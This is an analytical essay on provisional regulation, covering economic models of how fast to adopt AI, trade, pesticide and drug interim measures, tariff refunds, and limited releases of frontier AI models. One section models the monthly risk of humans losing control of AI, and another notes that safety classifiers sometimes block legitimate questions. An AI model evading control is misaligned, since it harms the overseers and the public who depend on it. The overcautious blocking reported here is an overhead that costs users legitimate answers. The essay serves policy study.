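In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about building on wild land, and Claude Henry, writing about irreversible investments, showed that people who make a choice they cannot undo give up the chance to act on later information. Somebody who considers only the average outcome overlooks this loss and will therefore go ahead too often.

Suppose a new technology would bring a benefit of 10 this year. After that, it is equally likely to bring society a gain of 60 or a loss of 50. If nobody can withdraw it once it is released, releasing it now is worth 10 + 30 − 25, or 15 on average. But if research during the year would reveal whether the technology is beneficial, the authority can wait and release it only if it is, which is worth 30 on average. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

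The result changes if people can learn about the technology only by using it. The authority then learns nothing by waiting a year. It loses this year's 10 and faces the same gamble, worth 5, next year. It can do better by releasing the technology to a tenth of users, if a trial that small reveals the answer and the authority can keep it from growing. In the bad case, society is left with a tenth of the harm.

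| Conditions | Release to all now | Wait a year | Release to a tenth now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research teaches, release cannot be undone | 15 | 30 | 28.5 |
| Only use teaches, release cannot be undone | 15 | 5 | 28.5 |
| Only use teaches, release can be undone | 40 | 5 | 31 |

Economists disagree about the pace of AI mostly because they choose different rows of this table. This can be hard to notice, since they all agree that the risks are uncertain and that society will learn more.

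### Learning over time or through use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about a new technology as time passes, regardless of how many people use it. Their model has many sectors, each of which can switch to the new technology, which grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best path is to start with the least dangerous sectors and speed up adoption later.

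In their numerical example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening and, if it does, takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, the estimated chance falls to about 8%. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 at 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power, while the benefits lost through a short delay matter less.

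Private firms move faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing each sector's use of the technology by the expected damage that firms ignore. If firms in one sector ignored damage equal to their whole output, then with the slower growth rate and the other numbers above, the tax would start at about 36% of output and fall to about 15% after 20 years without a disaster. This is close to a provisional charge that falls as the evidence improves, except that firms get no refund of their early payments. A simpler alternative would bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date.

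Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces the assumption about learning. In his two-period model, harm can be discovered only when people use AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose AI brings benefits of 1 a period, harmful AI also causes damage of 3 a period, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm was below 33%. If people learn by using AI and can stop, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 49%. Between those thresholds, society accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether it should continue.

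If adoption is permanent, the best policy in Gans's model is more cautious. With the same numbers, immediate full adoption is best only when the chance of harm is below about 21%. But some use can be worthwhile even when the technology would do more harm than good on average. At a 36% chance of harm, the best choice is to let about 44% of potential users adopt it, since the information gained is worth the risk of permanent damage to this group.

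Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans replies that this works best when a product behaves in the laboratory as it does in the world, as many physical products do, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but have much broader effects once many people use it. Testing can also delay a product that does no harm overall. For example, a test might show that generative AI makes assessment harder and discourages students but miss the new, personalised ways of learning that it brings over the longer term.

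Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans less than their headline results suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that experiments in a few sectors could be useful if early use helps people learn, and Gans accepts the case for delay when laboratory research is informative and adoption is irreversible. Their examples also concern different harms. Using a chatbot in schools is a reasonable way to find out whether it helps or discourages students, provided that schools can change course and the damage is limited. Using a technology is a poor way to learn about a harm that arrives all at once, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

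### When developers are more optimistic than regulators

A tax or liability rule works only if the firm expects to pay roughly what the harm would cost. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that is sincerely more optimistic than society. Suppose a model would cause $1 billion of damage if it went wrong, and society puts the chance of that at 10% while the developer puts it at 1%. Society then expects a cost of $100 million, but the developer expects to pay only $10 million. A developer that would earn $50 million from the release goes ahead, even if it must pay for all the damage. A developer without enough assets to pay the damages has even weaker incentives to avoid harm.

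Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator limit the number of users instead of charging the developer in advance. The charge would have to be adjusted for the developer's optimism, which the regulator cannot observe, and a developer that knows the formula will claim to be pessimistic to pay less. Under their proposal, the regulator allows full release if uncertainty is low. If it is high, the regulator limits the model to a set number of users, then approves a wider release or orders its withdrawal once the results are in. In their theoretical model, this achieves the best outcome for society without the regulator having to know the developer's beliefs.

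The mechanism has the main parts of a provisional permission, including an interim limit and a final determination. It assumes that the regulator weighs the risks correctly, though Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that dominant firms might influence the regulator's decisions. The developer in the model has no rival, so the user limit gives no competitor an advantage.

If nobody can reverse the first release, Guerreiro and colleagues' recommendation reduces to allowing the model or forbidding it. Gans still finds a use for partial release, because in his version early users cannot give the technology up but the regulator can still stop others from adopting it. Guerreiro and colleagues instead assume there is no later decision that the evidence could inform. An AI model that stays on the developer's own computers is closer to Gans's case. Once its weights are public, limiting the number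 of users has little effect.

### Limits that a regulator will keep to

A regulator may announce a sensible plan and later have reasons to abandon it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. A firm may change its conduct to influence the next policy. The regulator may rule out dangers that justified the original plan. Or the technology may have spread so far that enforcing the plan no longer seems worthwhile.

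Their model combines learning through use with learning over time. Scaling up a technology reveals more about it but cannot be undone, while waiting may reveal more but delays the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society is. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm can scale up the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology, and revises it as information arrives. The firm pays nothing as long as it stays below the cap.

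The cap works even though the regulator does not know what the firm knows. If a firm that likes risk more than society does still chooses to go slower than the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and society benefits from its caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the cap gives the best worst-case guarantee across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences the model allows. Among policies with this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would always have reason to continue. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), considered learning only through development.

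The proof leaves practical problems unsolved. A regulator has to measure the scale of a technology before capping it, and has to revise the cap on time. The regulator in the proof is also free of the pressures on real officials, who may keep a cap too low to avoid blame or raise it because a large company complains.

### Choosing the length of a delay

Waiting can make a technology safer as well as show whether it is safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) describes a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, stronger models and safety research. The safety research reduces the danger of every later model. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling and, so that a foreign rival does not catch up, to limit how long it will delay development.

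Keeping both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In the example, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, this would take about 17 months at the assumed productivity. Development normally takes 18 months and the regulator allows a delay of 12, so the laboratory has 30 months in all. If safety research proved less than about 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises. Even higher productivity might not be enough, because the laboratory also needs time and computing power to develop the model.

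Under one policy in the example, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as assumed, a policy of this type could reduce that loss to 4.1%. These numbers are also only as good as the AI Futures Project's judgments behind them. But the calculation shows why evidence about the productivity of safety research is worth having before a regulator fixes an interim period. A regulator that overestimates this productivity will either miss its deadline or have to let development continue above the risk ceiling.

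## Why do provisional measures outlast their deadlines?

A regulator can set a sensible interim period and still never make a final decision. Sometimes nobody is responsible for gathering the missing evidence, or nothing happens when the deadline passes. Sometimes people have come to depend on the interim rule, or politicians find it easier to extend the rule than to settle the underlying question. Trade law has the clearest statement of what a government must do in return for acting early, yet the EU has kept a provisional ban on five beef hormones under that law since 2003.

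### Four conditions for acting on insufficient evidence

The WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health normally requires a government to base its restrictions on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 makes an exception when there is too little evidence for one. The WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, set out four conditions in a 1999 case about fruit and nut imports:

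- The relevant scientific evidence must be insufficient.
- The government must base the measure on the pertinent information it has.
- It must seek the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
- It must review the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A government that fails any one of the four requirements loses the exception. Japan, the defendant, wanted exporters to test their quarantine treatment separately on each variety of apple, cherry, nectarine and walnut, in case a treatment that worked on one variety failed on another. It lost because the information it had collected did not address whether variety made a difference. That information would also have been fairly easy to collect, so about four years without a proper review was too long. The Appellate Body decides case by case how long is reasonable, based partly on how hard the information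 is to get. This is fair to a government with a difficult scientific question, but nobody knows the deadline until there is a ruling in a dispute.

In a later case, the Appellate Body explained that evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment. Disagreement among scientists is not enough, nor is the possibility of further research, since more research is always possible. The government should be able to identify the gaps in the evidence and the steps it will take to fill them, but it does not have to guarantee results. The Appellate Body called insufficiency a "transitory" state.

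Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, raised the problem of a government that properly adopts a provisional measure and then refuses to do the research. If the measure must be withdrawn, the public loses its protection because officials were negligent, even though the danger may be real. If the measure stays, the duty to do research has very little force.

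### The ban on beef hormones

Cattle farmers in the United States and several other countries use hormones to make animals grow faster on less feed. The EU has banned meat from cattle treated with any of six such hormones since 1989. The WTO ruled against the ban in 1997 and 1998 because the EU had not based it on a risk assessment.

The EU then commissioned new studies, and its scientific committee concluded that one hormone, oestradiol, should be considered a carcinogen and that the data on the other five were not enough to quantify the risk. The European Union's *Directive 2003/74/EC* (2003) therefore kept a permanent ban on oestradiol and prohibited the other five "provisionally" while the EU looked for more information. This made no difference to American ranchers, but the EU could now rely on Article 5.7 to defend a ban that was already 14 years old.

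The directive required the European Commission to seek more data and keep the ban under "regular review", but set no date. In 2007 EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, reviewed the evidence published since 2002 and found no grounds for revising the earlier assessments. Laboratories had developed more sensitive tests for hormone residues but had not used them widely, so there was still too little data on how much hormone people were eating. Nobody seems to have had much reason to pay for that work. The countries that allow hormones regard their safety as settled, and a European government that wanted to keep the ban had little to gain from a study that might undermine it.

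The WTO never decided whether the provisional ban met the four conditions. The EU brought a case in 2004, arguing that it had complied with the earlier ruling and that the United States should drop its retaliatory tariffs. The panel ruled against the EU in March 2008, after expecting to report in October 2006. In October 2008 the Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding on the provisional ban, according to the US Trade Representative's history of the case, *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*. The panel had required a "critical mass" of new evidence before established science could count as insufficient, while the Appellate Body thought that serious doubts from one respected source could be enough. It also found that the affiliations of two scientific experts had compromised the panel's impartiality. It could not complete the analysis itself, so it told the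 two sides to start new proceedings.

In 2009 the EU instead agreed to open a duty-free quota for hormone-free beef, and in return the United States suspended its tariffs. The quota grew to 45,000 tonnes, and in 2019 the EU agreed to reserve 35,000 tonnes of it for American beef, phased in over seven years. An Irish parliamentary answer described the 2009 agreement as an "interim solution" (Oireachtas, 2019).

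By then many people had reasons to keep the ban. European cattle farmers feared competition from cheaper beef, and consumers were already suspicious of the meat supply after mad cow disease, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*. American ranchers who had switched to hormone-free production had a quota to protect. In 2026 the amended text of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/22/EC* (1996) still listed the five hormones as provisionally prohibited.

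The EU may be right to keep these hormones out of its food, since governments are entitled to be more cautious than international standards require. But if it will not accept any risk it cannot quantify, modestly better data are unlikely to change its mind, and the ban is not really provisional.

### Missing pesticide studies

In the United States, a company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it. The EPA can grant a conditional registration while some required studies are missing, and usually gives the company one to four years to supply them. For a new active ingredient, the EPA must find that the company has not had enough time to produce the data, that use in the meantime will not cause unreasonable harm, and that this use is in the public interest.

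EPA did not know how many of these conditions companies had met. GAO's *Pesticides* (2013) reports that EPA's database listed 11,205 of 16,156 active registrations (69%) as conditional. The true share was lower by an unknown amount, because staff had also used the label for unrelated matters, such as changes to package wording, and the software did not let them remove it once a company had supplied its studies.

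Twenty product managers were each responsible for about 800 registrations and tracked them with spreadsheets, handwritten notes or memory. The law allowed EPA to cancel a registration if the data did not arrive, but someone first had to notice that the data were missing. Otherwise the product stayed on the market, as drugs with late confirmatory trials do.

EPA registered the weedkiller foramsulfuron in November 2002, and two studies of its effects on other plants were due in December 2004. They were still missing when the agency reviewed the product in 2012. The maker of the insecticide acetamiprid submitted a honeybee study in 2001, before EPA granted the registration, but about ten years later the agency discovered that it had never reviewed the study. A company can therefore meet its deadline without bringing the final determination any closer.

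EPA argued that such cases were unusual. It examined 544 registrations granted between 2004 and 2010 and concluded that companies had completed 96% of the required actions on time. GAO could not verify this because some supporting documents were missing. EPA officials also said that a conditionally registered pesticide had already met the safety standard, and they could not recall missing data ever leading them to cancel a registration. That is somewhat reassuring about the pesticides, but it also suggests that EPA either asked for studies it did not need or made little use of the results.

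GAO had reported the same lack of tracking in 1986, when EPA said it was developing an automated system. According to EPA's *Conditional Registration* (2014), a summary of its response to the audit, staff in 2014 had new codes and training but were still waiting for the system. GAO did not accept that the system was in place until June 2024, 38 years after the first warning. By then EPA had stopped using conditional registration for new active ingredients.

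### New chemicals and orders without an end date

Other chemicals come under the Toxic Substances Control Act. A company must notify EPA before making a new one, and the agency has 90 days to review it. If EPA has too little information to judge the risk, section 5(e) provides for regulation "pending development of information". EPA issues an order, usually negotiated with the company, that may limit how the company uses or disposes of the chemical and require it to run tests.

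Until 2016 a company could generally start production if EPA did nothing before the review period ended. Congress changed this, and the company now has to wait for a decision. GAO found in 2023 that EPA had typically met the 90-day limit for reviews less than 10% of the time since 2017. The statute sets no comparable deadline for reviewing an order once it is in force.

Some orders let a company make a set quantity of a chemical but require a study before it makes any more. As long as the company obeys, this limits exposure while the evidence is missing, even if officials forget about the chemical. But it gives the company a reason to stay below the threshold. If the study costs $1 million and the company earns $4 a kilogram, the study is worth running only if the company expects to sell at least another 250,000 kilograms. A chemical with a small market can therefore remain under an interim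 order indefinitely, which may be acceptable if few people are exposed to it.

The provisional order for GenX, a chemical that DuPont used to make non-stick coatings, shows what can go wrong when a regulator does not inspect for compliance. In January 2009 EPA required DuPont to capture or destroy 99% of the releases from the process and to carry out further toxicity tests. In June 2017 a newspaper reported that GenX was in the drinking water around Wilmington, North Carolina, downstream of the factory. EPA's inspector general reported in 2020 that the agency had relied on information from the companies and had not inspected the factory for compliance with the order until June 2017. Much of the pollution came from another process at the site, which the order did not cover, so better inspection might not have prevented it. EPA published its final toxicity assessment in October 2021, more than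 12 years after the order.

### Repeated extensions of the fentanyl ban

Fentanyl is a powerful opioid that causes most fatal overdoses in the United States. Traffickers used to get around the ban on illicit versions by altering the molecule slightly. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used an emergency power to temporarily ban a class of fentanyl-related substances defined by their chemical structure. Bans under this power last two years, with a possible third if proceedings for a permanent ban are under way.

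A permanent ban ordinarily requires a scientific and medical evaluation of the substance. The class potentially covered thousands of substances, many of which nobody had ever made, so the agencies could not realistically have evaluated them all in three years. Congress extended the ban on 6 February 2020, the day it was due to expire, and moved the deadline to May 2021. Further extensions followed, mostly in bills to keep the government funded. Two of them, in the winter of 2021–22, added three weeks each. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after it began.

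This scheme had an automatic end date, but Congress kept extending it. Few politicians wanted to explain why they had let a ban on fentanyl-like drugs lapse, even though prosecutors could still have used an older law against drugs that closely resemble banned ones. Congress found prison sentences harder to settle. Civil rights groups objected to mandatory minimum terms for substances that might be harmless, and federal scientists told Congress in 2021 that some members of the class seemed to have little opioid effect. That September, the Biden administration proposed a permanent ban without most of those minimum terms and with a way to remove harmless substances. By extending the temporary ban, Congress could keep it in force without settling either issue. The 2025 law made research on the class easier but kept the minimum terms and created no special procedure for removing harmless substances.

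Supporters of the ban could cite GAO figures, published in 2021, showing that law enforcement encounters with these substances fell by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. The American ban probably does not explain the whole fall, because China, then the main source of illicit fentanyl, banned the whole class in May 2019, and traffickers were also moving to fentanyl made in Mexico.

### The permission that ended on time

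The EU's 2003 directive on hormones also contained an interim measure that ended on schedule. It let vets keep using oestradiol until 14 October 2006 to bring cows, horses, sheep and goats into heat for breeding, because some countries had no good alternative yet. The directive also allowed oestradiol, with no end date, for treating cattle with an infected womb or a dead calf retained in it, but required the Commission to report on alternatives within two years and make any necessary proposals the following year.

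| Interim measure in the 2003 directive | What the law required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use oestradiol for breeding | End on 14 October 2006 | Ended on that date |
| Permission to use it for two conditions in cattle | Report within two years, proposals the year after | Proposals in June 2007, permission removed in late 2008 |
| Ban on five other hormones | "Regular review" | Still provisional in 2026 |

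The more specific the instruction, the sooner the measure ended. This is only suggestive, since it is easier to find out whether vets have another drug than whether small residues in meat cause cancer. An end date is also much more likely to hold when officials can accept the consequences of a lapse, which was easier with the breeding permission than with the fentanyl ban. Vets had three years to change their methods, and drug companies had time to get alternatives approved. If the permission lapsed, the worst likely result was some inconvenience for farmers, whereas members of Congress feared being blamed for deaths if the fentanyl ban lapsed.

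## Can the cost of a mistaken interim measure be repaid?

Some provisional measures turn out to be unjustified after somebody has already lost money or business. Lawyers distinguish restitution, which gives back what one received, from compensation, which covers what somebody else lost. Most schemes that repay anything offer restitution with interest. That is enough for some firms, but others have lost far more than they paid in. The largest recent test is the refund of the emergency tariffs that the United States began collecting in 2025.

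### Tariffs with no plan for repayment

President Trump imposed the tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that gives the president economic powers in a declared emergency. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Customs said it had collected about $166 billion from 330,000 importers, according to States Newsroom's *Trump's tariffs were ruled illegal. Where's the refund of $166 billion* (2026). The majority opinion did not address refunds. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, expected the refund process to be a "mess", SCOTUSblog reported.

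The emergency tariffs were not provisional obligations. The president did not impose them as a temporary measure while waiting for better evidence, and the case depended on the limits of presidential power, which no further evidence could resolve. So nobody had planned how to settle the bills afterward. In a dumping case, customs leaves the bill for each shipment open until it knows the final rate. For the emergency tariffs, it followed its ordinary routine, in which it "liquidates" an entry, meaning that it fixes the final bill, usually about ten months after the goods arrive. After another 90 days, customs cannot reopen the bill on its own authority.

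Some importers saw the danger before the ruling and asked the US Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes, for protection. According to EY, the government replied that the court could order refunds with interest even after liquidation, and the court denied an injunction. More than 1,500 importers had sued by the time of the Supreme Court's decision (Bloomberg Government's *Act Fast for Tariff Refunds as Trump Walks Back DOJ Assurances*). The government had promised refunds to companies that sued, but most importers had not.

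### The court orders and the refund portal

One judge, Richard Eaton of the U.S. Court of International Trade, hears all the refund cases. On 5 March, in *Atmus Filtration, Inc. v. United States* (2026), he wrote that every importer of record, the person or firm legally responsible for the customs declaration, should benefit from the ruling. He ordered customs to remove the tariffs from all bills that were still open or that it could still correct, which left out bills that were already final. On 7 April, in *Euro-Notions Florida, Inc. v. U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), he added the final bills but suspended the order to the extent that it required immediate compliance.

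Customs opened a refund portal called CAPE (Consolidated Administration and Processing of Entries) on 20 April. An importer or its broker submits a list of shipments, customs recalculates the duty, and the Treasury pays the refund into the importer's bank account. The first phase accepted entries that customs had not yet liquidated, or had liquidated within the previous 80 days. Customs estimated that this covered about 63% of the entries due a refund, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

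More entries fell outside the 80-day window during the two months that customs took to build the portal. For goods that arrived in mid-March 2025, customs would have liquidated the entries in late January 2026 on the usual timetable. Those entries were still eligible when the Supreme Court ruled, but the window had closed for them by the time the portal opened.

A second phase began in June for some entries whose details importers still had to correct. A third began in late July for final bills, but only for companies that had sued, and there were about 3,700 cases by then. Eaton had issued an order on 17 July giving customs the legal authority it said it lacked. Customs then cleared nearly 16 million more imports in just over two weeks, according to Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase*. That speed suggests the main obstacle for final bills had been legal rather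 than technical.

By mid-July customs had sent the Treasury about $86.3 billion in IEEPA duty refunds to pay out, including interest, according to a U.S. Court of International Trade order of 15 July. Another 9,837 refunds were held up because the importers had not supplied bank details. The total reached roughly $100 billion by 31 July (Thomson Reuters' *IEEPA duty refund processing update*).

Later figures include other kinds of customs refund. Baranovsky (2026), in *Charted*, used Treasury data to put all customs refunds from May to September at $134 billion. The Treasury does not say how much of this was for emergency tariffs, but ordinary refunds came to only $7.5 billion in the previous fiscal year. If they continued at that pace, refunds of emergency tariffs came to about $130 billion. Since that sum includes interest, more than $36 billion of the original duties probably had not been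 refunded by the end of September.

### Importers still waiting

The government appealed the order to refund all importers in June. It argues that Eaton cannot order refunds for importers who have not sued, because in 2025 the Supreme Court barred federal courts from issuing "universal injunctions", orders that benefit people outside the case. Eaton considers his court different because it has exclusive national jurisdiction over these claims and the Constitution requires duties to be uniform nationwide. In August the government was still arguing that he had overstepped his authority (ABC News' *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers*, 2026).

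A class action may avoid the dispute, because members of a class are parties to the case. Eaton certified a nationwide class of importers on 8 October. *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the class's lawyers asked him in November to order refunds for the whole class, and that the government has until 9 December to respond. Thousands of importers had still not received their money, among them small businesses with technical errors in their submissions and people who had bought goods online through a third-party importer. An importer has two years from the date of a deposit to sue, so claims start to expire in February 2027.

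Final bills protect importers from demands that arrive years late and let the government know when it can spend what it has collected. But finality works badly when the whole charge may have been unlawful. Two importers who paid the same unlawful tariff could be treated differently because only one had a lawyer who sued in time.

### Interest, lost sales and customers

Researchers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated in March that interest on the refunds was adding about $700 million a month to the government's bill, or about 5% a year on $166 billion. That interest may not cover what the delay cost a small firm. At 5%, an importer that waited a year for $50,000 would receive $2,500 in interest, but it would have paid $6,000 if it had borrowed the money at 12%.

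Interest also doesn't compensate for lost sales. Busy Baby, a Minnesota company that makes baby products in China, left goods overseas because its owner could not afford the tariffs on them. Her lawyer told States Newsroom that she had also dropped plans to expand and hire. She paid no duty on the goods she left behind, so a refund would not cover them. Barton O'Brien, who sells dog clothing and absorbed the tariffs rather than raise prices, said a refund would not "cover the hole left by the tariffs".

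Suppose three importers each face a duty of $100,000 and respond differently. The table shows where they and their customers end up after a full refund, ignoring interest.

| Importer's response | Importer's loss before the refund | Refund | Importer's final position | Customers' final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the duty and keeps prices the same | $100,000 | $100,000 | Back where it started | No loss |
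| Recovers the duty through higher prices and loses $15,000 of profit on fewer sales | $15,000 | $100,000 | $85,000 better off | $100,000 worse off |
| Leaves the goods abroad and loses $40,000 of profit | $40,000 | Nothing | $40,000 worse off | Go without the goods |

The refund goes to whoever paid customs, so it can overpay a company that passed the cost on and give nothing to one that stopped importing. Customers have no claim on it unless they were the importer of record. Uhrmacher and McMillan (2026), in *We're Publishing the Tariff Refunds the Government Has Refused to Disclose*, searched the financial disclosures of thousands of public companies and found 343 that mentioned refunds, worth more than $28 billion in total. At least nine said they were using the money for bonuses. Customs would not say which companies had received refunds, which makes it harder for customers to find out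 whether a seller has been repaid.

Some shoppers have sued retailers over tariff refunds. Home Depot opposed combining the proposed class actions because it saw too many economic differences between them, according to Law360's *Home Depot, Others Fight Bid To Merge Tariff Refund Suits*. Those differences are a real difficulty, since a retailer may have raised the price of one tap by the full tariff and another by nothing, and shipping costs or demand may explain part of any increase.

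Under European Union law, since the San Giorgio judgment of 1983, a member state has been able to refuse to repay an unlawful charge if the trader passed it on to customers and a refund would unjustly enrich the trader. This stops the trader from collecting twice, but it leaves the money with the government that broke the law, and the customers still get nothing.

### Energy rates subject to refund

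American energy law provides for refunds when an interim rate increase proves unjustified. An interstate gas pipeline or an electric utility that wants to raise a regulated wholesale rate files the new rate with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which can suspend the increase for up to five months while it investigates. After that the company can charge the higher rate even if the case is unfinished, but the commission can make the increase subject to refund. The company has to show that the increase is justified, and it returns any unjustified part with interest.

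Suppose a customer pays $100,000 a month, the company raises the charge to $120,000, and 18 months later the commission approves $108,000. The customer gets back $12,000 for each of the 18 months, or $216,000 in total, plus interest. The commission can also make the company keep detailed accounts of who paid the increase and on whose behalf. Customs had no record of who ultimately bore the emergency tariffs.

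Neither side is fully repaid. If the commission approves the whole increase, the company cannot recover the revenue it lost during the suspension. Customers who challenge an existing electricity rate can normally get refunds covering at most 15 months, and a successful complaint against an existing gas pipeline rate lowers only future bills.

The wholesale customer is often a local utility, which then has to pass the refund on to households. In Federal Power Commission v. Tennessee Gas Transmission (1962), the Supreme Court called the protection of a refund "somewhat illusory", partly because people move before the money reaches them. The court upheld an order that made the pipeline lower its rates immediately, before the case ended. Good records and interest make a refund fairer, and a shorter interim period leaves less to refund.

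### The undertaking in damages

Private litigants often have to promise more than a refund. In England, a company that wants an interim injunction, which restrains its opponent until the trial, must normally give an undertaking in damages. This is a promise to compensate the opponent, including for lost profits, if the court later decides that it should not have granted the injunction.

The sums can be large in patent cases. In August 2006 the French drug company Servier obtained an injunction that stopped the Canadian company Apotex from selling a cheaper generic version of the blood-pressure drug perindopril in Britain. The High Court held Servier's patent invalid in July 2007, and in 2008 it awarded Apotex £17.5 million, based on an estimate of the sales Apotex would have made without the injunction. Servier then argued that Apotex should get nothing because making the drug in Canada had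 infringed a Canadian patent. The UK Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2014, eight years after the injunction.

The undertaking to Apotex did not repay everyone who had bought the more expensive drug. Courts can require a promise that also covers third parties, but those parties have to prove what would have happened without the injunction. In 2007 Sanofi obtained an injunction that kept Apotex's version of clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, off the Australian market, and promised to compensate anyone the injunction harmed. After the patent was ruled invalid, the Australian government, which subsidises medicines, claimed about A$325 million because the injunction had delayed a price cut. The High Court of Australia dismissed the claim in December 2024 because the government had not proved that Apotex would otherwise have applied for the subsidised listing that would have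 triggered the cut.

Governments usually avoid giving such promises. In 1974, in a case about the prices of Librium and Valium, the House of Lords held that the Crown does not normally have to give an undertaking when it seeks an injunction to enforce the law. US federal rules also exempt the government from posting security. When the trade court ruled against the emergency tariffs in May 2025, an appeals court reinstated them while the case continued. Customs went on collecting them for almost nine months, and the government did not have to guarantee importers anything.

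The case for the exemption is that officials might fail to act against a real danger if they feared a large bill for damages. But the exemption leaves the cost with a firm that did nothing wrong, although the whole public benefits from the caution. Returning any wrongly collected money, with interest, is a reasonable minimum, since it leaves the government no worse off than if it had never taken the money. Paying for lost profits is harder to justify in every case, because the government never received them and would have to raise the money from taxpayers.

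### Losses that money cannot restore

Before granting an interim injunction, courts consider whether money could make up for a mistake. Under the House of Lords' test in American Cyanamid v. Ethicon (1975), a judge who finds a serious question to be tried asks whether damages would adequately compensate the applicant if the court refused the order and the applicant later won. If so, the judge will normally refuse it. If not, the judge asks whether the applicant's undertaking to pay damages would adequately protect the other side. When money cannot fully protect either party, the judge weighs the harm of granting the order against the harm of refusing it.

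A regulator could make the same comparison before choosing a provisional measure. Suppose it can either hold $10 million of a firm's money for a year or stop sales that would have earned the firm $10 million in profit. Suppose also that the final determination clears the product. If the regulator held the money and returns it with 5% interest, and the firm's capital costs 10%, the firm has lost $500,000. If the regulator stopped the sales, the firm has lost $10 million and perhaps some customers permanently. A restriction such as the suspension of Anthropic's models collects no money, so the regulator has nothing to refund when it ends.

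People who wanted the product lose something too. A patient who went without a useful drug for a year cannot get that year back, and a court would struggle to value that loss for each of thousands of patients. Bombardier handed control of its jet programme to Airbus and did not get it back when the jets were later found not to have injured American industry.

But a refundable deposit leaves the product on sale. A regulator that expects serious injuries may have good reason to stop sales, even though it could refund a mistaken deposit much more easily than it could compensate for a mistaken ban.

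## Have frontier AI models already been released under provisional terms?

Yes, since 2025 AI companies have released several models with extra safeguards, or only to selected users, because they were unsure how much harm the models could do. In June 2026 a US government order also kept two models offline for more than two weeks while officials examined a weakness in the safeguards of one of them. Most of these limits had no deadline, and those that ended did so when the company or the government was ready.

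### Biology safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that the company's policy required for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

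The protections overlap, so one can stop what another misses. They include classifiers, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic pays to run the classifiers, which sometimes block legitimate questions that resemble dangerous ones. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that other developers might follow if Anthropic could restrain itself without suffering economically.

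OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate websites and software by itself. It rated the model "High" for biological risk without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under its policy, the rating brought stronger safeguards, including monitors that check conversations about biology. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating in August.

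Anthropic went on to apply its protections to later models. According to its Transparency Hub, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5 because the company treats it as capable enough to need them. There was little reason to settle whether Opus 4 had needed them, since the safeguards were affordable and more capable models soon replaced it. The provisional measure became the normal way to release a model, which may well be the right outcome, but the awaited evidence was not the reason for it.

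### The limited release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than its predecessors at finding flaws in software, but decided not to offer it to the public. Attackers can use such flaws to break into computer systems, so defenders need to find them first. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase.

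Here Anthropic was fairly sure what the model could do, but was waiting for evidence that its safeguards would work. It planned to test and refine new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model before making Mythos-class models broadly available. The plan had no date, but it specified what had to happen before the limit ended. In the meantime, most companies could not use the model to check their own software, and Anthropic gave up the sales.

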